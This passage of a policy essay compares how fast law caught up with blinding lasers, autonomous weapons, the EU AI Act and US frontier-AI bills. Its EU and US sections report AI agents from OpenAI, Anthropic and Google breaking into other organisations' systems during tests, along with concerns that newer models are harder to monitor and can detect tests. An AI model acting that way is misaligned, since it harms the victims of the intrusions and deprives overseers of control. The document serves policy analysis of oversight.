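where *P* is the diameter of the pupil and *s* the diameter of the spot. In dim light the pupil may be 7 millimetres wide and the spot 0.02 millimetres, which makes the light more than 100,000 times as intense. Binoculars with 50-millimetre lenses gather about 50 times as much light as the bare eye, so soldiers looking through them would be in the most danger.

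Armed forces came close to using blinding lasers. In 1982 the Royal Navy took lasers to the Falklands War to dazzle Argentine pilots, though according to British government papers they were never used in action. By 1995 the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical equipment, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable one that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away.

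Sweden and Switzerland had raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held expert meetings on what the lasers would do to people. In 1994 Sweden proposed a ban to the experts preparing the CCW's first review conference, and the conference adopted a version of it in Vienna on 13 October 1995.

The resulting protocol forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves a person seeing no more at 20 feet than someone with normal sight sees at 200. States may still make and store these weapons, and they may use lasers for other military purposes, such as measuring distances or wrecking sensors, even if those lasers sometimes blind people by accident. The ban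 protects only the naked eye and the eye with glasses or contact lenses, so it would not cover a laser that could blind only people looking through binoculars.

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. The weapon had one narrow use, and a rifle, a smoke screen or a temporary dazzler could usually serve instead. The United States had resisted a ban partly to protect its rangefinders and other useful lasers, and the final text still allowed those. The harm was also easy to picture, and generals could imagine their own soldiers coming home blind once other countries started selling the weapon.

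No army is known to have systematically blinded enemy soldiers with lasers since then. The ban may be only part of the reason, since armies did not want the weapon much and the protocol has no inspectors to discover violations. Vinge's objection about competition has little force here because armies gave up little by obeying the ban.

### One objection is enough

The CCW's members decide by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no state objects. An objector does not have to persuade anyone, or even give a reason. Suppose each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a text, and each decided independently. The chance that all of them would accept it is

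0.99<sup>128</sup> ≈ 0.28

The same text would be almost certain to pass with a two-thirds vote. Real governments do not decide independently of one another, and most small states will not block a text alone, so in practice the veto belongs mainly to the larger powers.

A protocol binds only the states that later consent to it, so a government that dislikes one can stay out. The consensus rule also lets that government stop the other members from adopting the protocol, at least within the CCW. The argument for the rule is that a weapons treaty matters most to the countries that have the weapons, and consensus keeps them in the negotiations.

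The Vienna conference of 1995 tested the rule on two weapons. States agreed to ban blinding lasers but not to tighten the rules on landmines, which many armies relied on. They settled for weak mine rules the following May. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, and 14 months later they had a treaty ready to sign. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, notes that states also banned cluster munitions outside the CCW, in 2008. Since 1996 the CCW's members have added only one protocol, which covers clearing up unexploded munitions and does not ban any weapon.

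A treaty made outside the CCW can be stronger and quicker to negotiate. The landmine ban was made this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Five of Russia's European neighbours, including Finland and Poland, had left it by early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

### Twelve years of talks

Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation, called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and just a year later the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts. The group cancelled its first session, planned for August 2017, because states had not paid their dues.

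In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, and they do not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, which was the point in dispute.

Four years later the members gave the experts a firmer task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, quotes this wording, which let diplomats discuss what a treaty might contain without acknowledging that they were drafting one.

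The experts also met for only two weeks in 2026, one in March and one that began on 31 August, so anything they left open in March had to wait nearly six months. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025, which set those dates, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

Meanwhile most governments voted for faster progress in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions on such matters are not binding. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Its 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in favour. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges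 UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked for a binding agreement by 2026. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026), but reaching consensus meant weakening the text. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours in closed session. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons behave predictably and reliably and that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

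### The conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU* that diplomats expected this. For much of the week, delegates had to negotiate informally behind closed doors. They also lost their hall to technicians preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

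The pro-treaty states had reason to be hopeful. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others proposed to start. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International and favours a treaty, followed the drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

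| Stage | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or possibly only "consider and formulate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

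By two in the morning the majority had already given up its demand for a treaty by accepting the word "instrument", which need not mean anything binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept it. Diplomats could only wait for new instructions or change the text, and the conference was already past its deadline.

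Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this "a significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The new mandate at least calls on states to produce a text, which the old one avoided doing. But the experts will still decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can use the same veto in 2028.

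Accounts differ on how much of the blame Russia deserves. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, and Antena 3 reports that diplomats thought the Americans had looked for a compromise in good faith. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others were behind Russia. This is hard to settle because, once Russia had used its veto, a government that privately disliked the treaty could let Russia take the blame. The United States had opposed negotiations in the General Assembly a month earlier and had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, so the veto probably blocked little that it wanted.

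### What armies already use

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular attack. The American Phalanx naval gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile by radar and fire at it without a further order once its crew has switched it to automatic. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from about 1990, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Governments are much more worried about autonomous weapons that target people, or that search for many kinds of target in places where civilians live.

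In Ukraine, both sides use drones that steer themselves over the last part of their flight, after an operator has chosen the target. This is well documented, and it means jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Azerbaijan used Israeli Harop drones against Armenian forces in 2020. The Harop's operators can choose targets through its camera, and nobody has shown publicly that it selected any without them.

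There is less evidence for claims of full autonomy. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which it described as programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had attacked in that mode or had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve an attack. In 2023 a Ukrainian developer claimed that its drones had carried out a few strikes without human oversight, but no independent source confirmed this. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, has made similar claims about a Russian drone.

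Investigators may never be able to settle such cases, because the wreck of a drone can show what its software could do but not whether someone pressed a button before it struck. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about public information in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claim that drones able to strike independently have been deployed in some conflicts, and adds that there has been no widespread rollout.

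Militaries already make heavy use of AI systems that suggest targets for people to approve. Antena 3 says that Israel and the United States have used them for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. According to Fakti.bg, the American military used Anthropic's AI to help hit nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many officers can review targets at the same time. These systems are not autonomous weapons if people really decide what to strike, but public reports seldom show how carefully anyone checked a particular target.

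Human approval can also be a weak safeguard. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both British airmen. A treaty that only required a person to approve each attack would have allowed this one.

### Whether existing law is enough

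Russia and the United States hold that existing humanitarian law can deal with autonomous weapons. That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. An army would break that law if it released a drone that could not tell a tank from a school bus. A Pentagon directive separately requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Opponents of new law also argue that a good machine might harm fewer civilians than a frightened soldier, and that a ban written too early could prevent that reduction in harm.

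These arguments resemble Bennett Moses's point that existing law already covers conduct with new technology, and they are partly right. But humanitarian law does not specify how long or over how large an area a drone may search unsupervised, or whether somebody must be able to call it back. The person who launches the weapon may not know what it will strike, when, or where. If it kills civilians, a prosecutor may find it hard to show that the commander intended or foresaw those deaths.

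The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on how armies use them. The treaty would still allow Phalanx guns, but it would add a duty that matters for control, because officials could check before an attack whether the weapon was predictable enough. Removing predictability from the September text was therefore a serious loss, although the experts could put it back.

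China's position has been less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that cannot be switched off and can learn in ways their makers did not expect. Hardly any army wants a weapon like that, so armies would give up almost nothing under the ban. China abstained in the October 2026 vote. The position of the main European arms producers is also unclear. Antena 3 reports both that NATO states supported or were open to a protocol, and that Britain, France and Germany opposed binding law.

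Few of the conditions that helped the laser ban apply to autonomous weapons. Autonomy is useful in almost every weapon that moves, and it becomes more useful when an enemy jams radio links. Ukrainian and Russian forces have found one substitute, which is to steer drones through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and an operator can still handle only one drone at a time. The cruelty of autonomous weapons is also less visible than that of blinding lasers, because an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one.

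Compliance with a ban would also be difficult to check. A manufacturer can remove the need for an operator's approval with a software update that doesn't change the drone's appearance. The laser protocol has no inspections, but its members had little reason to cheat.

### Dates for the two weapons

| Date | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the technology | no confirmed use in battle; British dazzle lasers at sea in 1982 | 1980, Phalanx guns on American warships |
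| First recognised harm or warning | 1986, Sweden and Switzerland at the Red Cross conference | November 2012, Human Rights Watch's call for a ban |
| First formal proposal | 1994, Sweden's proposal | August 2018, when Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty |
| First binding rule | July 1998, when the protocol came into force | none specific to these weapons |
| Effective enforcement | none; the protocol has no inspections | none |

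The first date for autonomous weapons depends on the definition. If only drones that choose human targets count, nobody can give a confirmed date.

Neither weapon has a complete lead time, *L*, without enforcement. The laser ban took about four years from proposal to binding rule. Most of that time came after the Vienna conference, because 20 states had to consent to the protocol and then wait six months. The proposal on autonomous weapons is already more than eight years old. If the CCW's members adopted a binding protocol in November 2028 and states joined it as quickly as they joined the laser protocol, it would come into force around September 2031. Russia and the United States would still be free to stay out.

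## The European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, its law for software, on 21 April 2021, the same day it proposed the Machinery Regulation. EU governments decide on such laws by qualified majority, so no single country could block the Act the way Russia blocked the weapons talks in Geneva. Even so, more than five years passed before officials could fine the developers of the most capable models, and in that time METR's time horizon rose from well under a minute to at least 16 hours.

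| Months since the proposal | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 31 | December 2023 | Parliament and the governments reach a political agreement |
| 39 | August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 45 | February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 51 | August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models have duties |
| 63 | August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers |
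| 79 | December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) |
| 87 | August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products begin (originally August 2027) |

The Act placed duties on hardly anyone when it entered into force in month 39. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. High-risk systems include programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components in products such as lifts.

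### A product law meets ChatGPT

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission treated an AI system as a product with a purpose. A program for sorting job applications would be high-risk because of that purpose, while a spam filter would face almost no requirements. This approach works badly for a model that can sort applications, write poems and debug software, because its developer need not decide what it is for. The proposal contained little about such models.

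Some governments noticed the gap early. Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, raised it in November 2021, and France proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, this rather technical question became the most contested part of the Act. The European Parliament voted for specific duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead.

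The compromise of December 2023 was a separate chapter with two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks the Commission expects these developers to address. These requirements are close to what supporters of early legislation ask for.

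Slow negotiations probably improved the law. If the EU had finished in 18 months, which is quick but not unusual, it would have adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Act would then have contained very little about the models that now cause most concern. Legislators could have added the chapter on those models later, but only by reopening a law that companies were already preparing to obey.

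### The compute threshold

The negotiators needed a way to tell which models have systemic risk. They settled on the amount of computation used in training, and the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if this exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> basic arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in use at each step, and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text.

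The threshold is useful to regulators because a developer can calculate *C* before training ends, whereas tests of ability come later and a model may detect them. But *C* is a proxy for ability, and developers have since found other ways to make models more capable.

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to produce an answer.

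In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests, although its training fell below the threshold. R1 was built on an earlier model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for that model, a third of the threshold, and the extra training for reasoning added only a little.

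Producing a token takes about 2 × *N* operations, so a 500-token answer from R1 takes about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations and a 50,000-token answer takes a hundred times as many. The longer chain of reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong. Neither adds to the training total, so a company can make a model more capable by letting it generate more tokens, without bringing it closer to the threshold.

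The threshold will also cover more unremarkable models as chips improve and more developers can afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For now, the damage is limited. The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost certainly exceed the threshold, and legislators anticipated part of the problem. Computation spent on fine-tuning before release counts towards the total, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

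### Delegated acts, a code and an office

The Commission can also change the threshold itself by a delegated act, a rule that it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. Parliament or the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is far quicker than passing a new law. The 2026 amendment uses the same procedure for robots and other machines. It removed them from the AI Act's full high-risk rules, and according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated acts that should apply by August 2028. Decisions can still be slow, because officials have to study the matter and agree on what to change.

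The EU set out the details of the duties on general-purpose models in a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months with the help of companies, researchers and campaigners, and published it in July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies an agreed way to show that they comply, while those that don't sign must find their own. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

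The code is soft law, but the duties behind it are binding, so it is stronger than the guidelines and charters that governments wrote for robots. Experts can revise it without a vote in Parliament. The drawback is that the companies with the most to lose help write it.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

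The AI Office is small for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of its staff work on AI safety, and a later AFP story puts the office's total staff at about 125. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. More staff would also not help if the office cannot access a model. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls.

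### Questions, and no fines

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents companies that had to reply. Officials asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, and asked more than 30 other companies for details of their training data and copyright policies. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

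By then the AI Office had more urgent incidents to deal with. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and made formal requests.

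On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined any developer of a general-purpose model under the Act.

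Four months without a fine is not in itself a bad sign, since France's data regulator took eight months to impose its large fine on Google after the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. It is more worrying that Brussels learned of some incidents from the press, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted in November. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* had reported in July that, according to officials, both companies briefed them before going public. Virkkunen also told reporters that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Even under a duty to report incidents, a company cannot report one until it detects it, and OpenAI needed about nine days to discover that its agents were responsible for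 the main attack.

Whether the Act applied to the tests is also disputed. Research, testing and development are exempt until a model goes on the market. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, think this exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered that officials can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

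KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points to Article 55 as the likely basis for this view. That provision requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them. The Commission's reading is reasonable, but it is easier to apply to a model that a company already sells, and the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. If a court sided with Benifei, the duties would begin only after the stage when these incidents happened. OpenAI could also argue that the attack took place three weeks before the Commission had any power to fine it.

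### What 29 experts expected

Doubts about whether the EU can keep up are older than these incidents. In *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and none thought it unlikely.

The study appeared in December 2025, but the researchers collected the answers in mid-2024. They used a policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements about policy, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey steers experts towards a common forecast. They invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part in all.

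The 81% comes from the first round and represents about 18 people. They were volunteers, only two came from industry, and people who expect regulation to fail may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what European experts believe, but it is more useful as a record of what some well-informed people, including five EU policymakers, thought before reasoning models appeared and before the Commission proposed any delay.

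One expert remarked that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. The experts ranked enough staff and money for the AI Office and national authorities as the best way to keep EU rules from going out of date, followed by updates through delegated acts. Both ranked above technology-neutral wording, which EU legislators have long favoured. Four-fifths of second-round respondents opposed continued reliance on self-regulation through standards and codes of practice, yet the EU had chosen a code for the most capable models.

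One respondent rejected the idea of a race between law and technology. In this expert's view, the claim that law lags behind is old and not universally true. The respondent argued that regulation sets out a society's values and expectations, and that new technologies have to fit them, "not the other way around".

The respondent's argument is right about some of the Act. The duty to reduce the risk of losing control of a model applied as well to the agents of 2026 as to the chatbots of 2023. The argument fails for the compute threshold, which reflects how developers built models at one moment and expresses no value. Legislators could conclude that they should put the values in the statute and leave the numbers to officials who can change them, which is roughly what the EU did. But even a timeless duty has no effect on a company that ignores it until somebody can enforce it, so the argument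 is a reply to the complaint that laws go out of date but not to the complaint that they arrive late.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk duties were to begin. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards explaining how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems.

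Critics argue that the EU failed to keep to its own timetable. European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline, and governments that had voted for the Act had not set up the offices to enforce it. No one had found that hiring programs were safer than legislators thought. The delays had little to do with the pace of AI and would have happened even if the technology had not advanced.

Defenders of the postponement can argue that the text was premature. Legislators had set the dates before anyone knew how to measure, for example, whether a hiring program is accurate enough, and without a standard a company has to guess what an inspector will accept. The amendment also corrected some of the law's substance by softening a duty to train staff in AI and narrowing the definition of a safety component to exclude features intended only for convenience. Being willing to revise a law written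 in ignorance is part of handling the Collingridge dilemma well.

Both accounts have some truth, but the first explains more of what happened. If the requirements had been the main problem, legislators would probably have rewritten them, but they mostly changed the dates. The chapter on general-purpose models is a much better example of legislators correcting a premature text, and they did that in 2022 and 2023, before the Act became law.

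For most high-risk systems, the delay postpones by 16 months the requirement that the people overseeing a system be able to override its decisions and stop it. Legal 500 notes that systems already on the market when the rules begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting the rules. Systems meant for public authorities are treated more strictly. Legislators did refuse to make the new dates depend on the standards being finished, which would have let slow committees postpone the law indefinitely.

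The postponement matters much less for the most capable models, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The amendment also shows that the EU can legislate quickly, since it took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. Legislators used it to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation under another law into such images made with Grok, the chatbot on X. The ban applied from 2 December, less than 11 months later. Unlike the harms that most rules for advanced AI address, this one was easy to understand and hardly anyone wanted to defend it.

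### The dates for general-purpose models

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First use of the technology | 2020, when companies began to build products on OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| First recognised harm or warning | February 2019, when OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse |
| First formal proposal | April 2021, the Commission's proposal |
| First binding rule | August 2025, the duties on developers |
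| Effective enforcement | not complete; formal requests since August 2026, but no penalty by early December |

The lead time, *L*, is 63 months if the power to fine counts as enforcement. If enforcement also requires a penalty, *L* had reached 67 months by early December 2026 and was still increasing. The starting date is also debatable, because the Commission's proposal contained so little about these models. If the count starts with the French text of May 2022, the EU took just over four years to get from a proposed duty to the power to fine.

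## The United States, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026 the United States Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI models, although its members had produced at least seven bills and drafts since July. The binding rules came from the states, which started earlier and required less.

### Three state laws and a veto

California's first bill on the subject, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Legislators passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the public might feel safe while smaller models did similar harm. This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on size, but it supports extending the bill to more models better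 than it supports a veto.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own.

| Bill | Main duty | Introduced | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care and be able to shut a model down | February 2024 | never; vetoed September 2024 | – |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
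| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo independent audits | early 2025 | 2028, for the audits | about 36 |

The months are not quite comparable. California's legislators added the framework duty to SB 53 only in July 2025, less than six months before it took effect. The Illinois count runs from the start of the state's two-year session, when bills with numbers as low as SB 315 are introduced, but the legislature passed the bill only shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

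Under the California and New York laws, the state can only seek fines, not stop a running model. California's law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws define critical incidents in terms of actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Nobody was hurt in the intrusion, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California as a loss of control.

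California may go further. Kornbluh describes an expert report, commissioned by Newsom, that proposes requiring developers to prove that their shutdown mechanism works and letting the state order a dangerous model shut down. The requirement would restore one of the main duties in the bill he vetoed in 2024, and the state's power to order a shutdown would be new.

### Two House bills on 23 July

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Work on both bills had begun before the admission. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released in June. The posted text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13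 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Every such developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, including any loss of control.
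- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which can see their unredacted records at any time. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts this tier at roughly five companies.

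The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

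Because this power extends to internal use, it could in principle have reached the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. But the Secretary would have needed evidence of a far larger danger than the theft of four private code repositories. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. The bill might prevent officials from using export controls this way again.

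The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If a small but capable model like DeepSeek's R1 became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model itself.

The verification organisations resemble the steamboat inspectors of 1838 because the companies they judge would hire them. But the bill includes protections that the steamboat law lacked. An organisation would have to show its independence from the industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if models it had verified proved too risky. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the organisations were still independent.

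The Kill Switch Act is narrower. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, want developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* explains that this includes stopping a model from producing any more output. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

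This bill probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the main model was internal. The sponsors may not have imagined such a case when they drafted the bill.

A requirement to keep an off switch would also have changed nothing in July, because OpenAI already had one. But later systems may be harder to stop, and a developer that has never had to build and test a shutdown mechanism may discover this only during an emergency. The bill's requirement to report incidents within 15 days helps only after a company notices an incident. The department would have to issue its rules within 90 days of enactment, which is quick by American standards.

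### A proposed ban, a recess and an accord

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Officials could act before an incident, because developing or deploying a system covered by the ban would be illegal.

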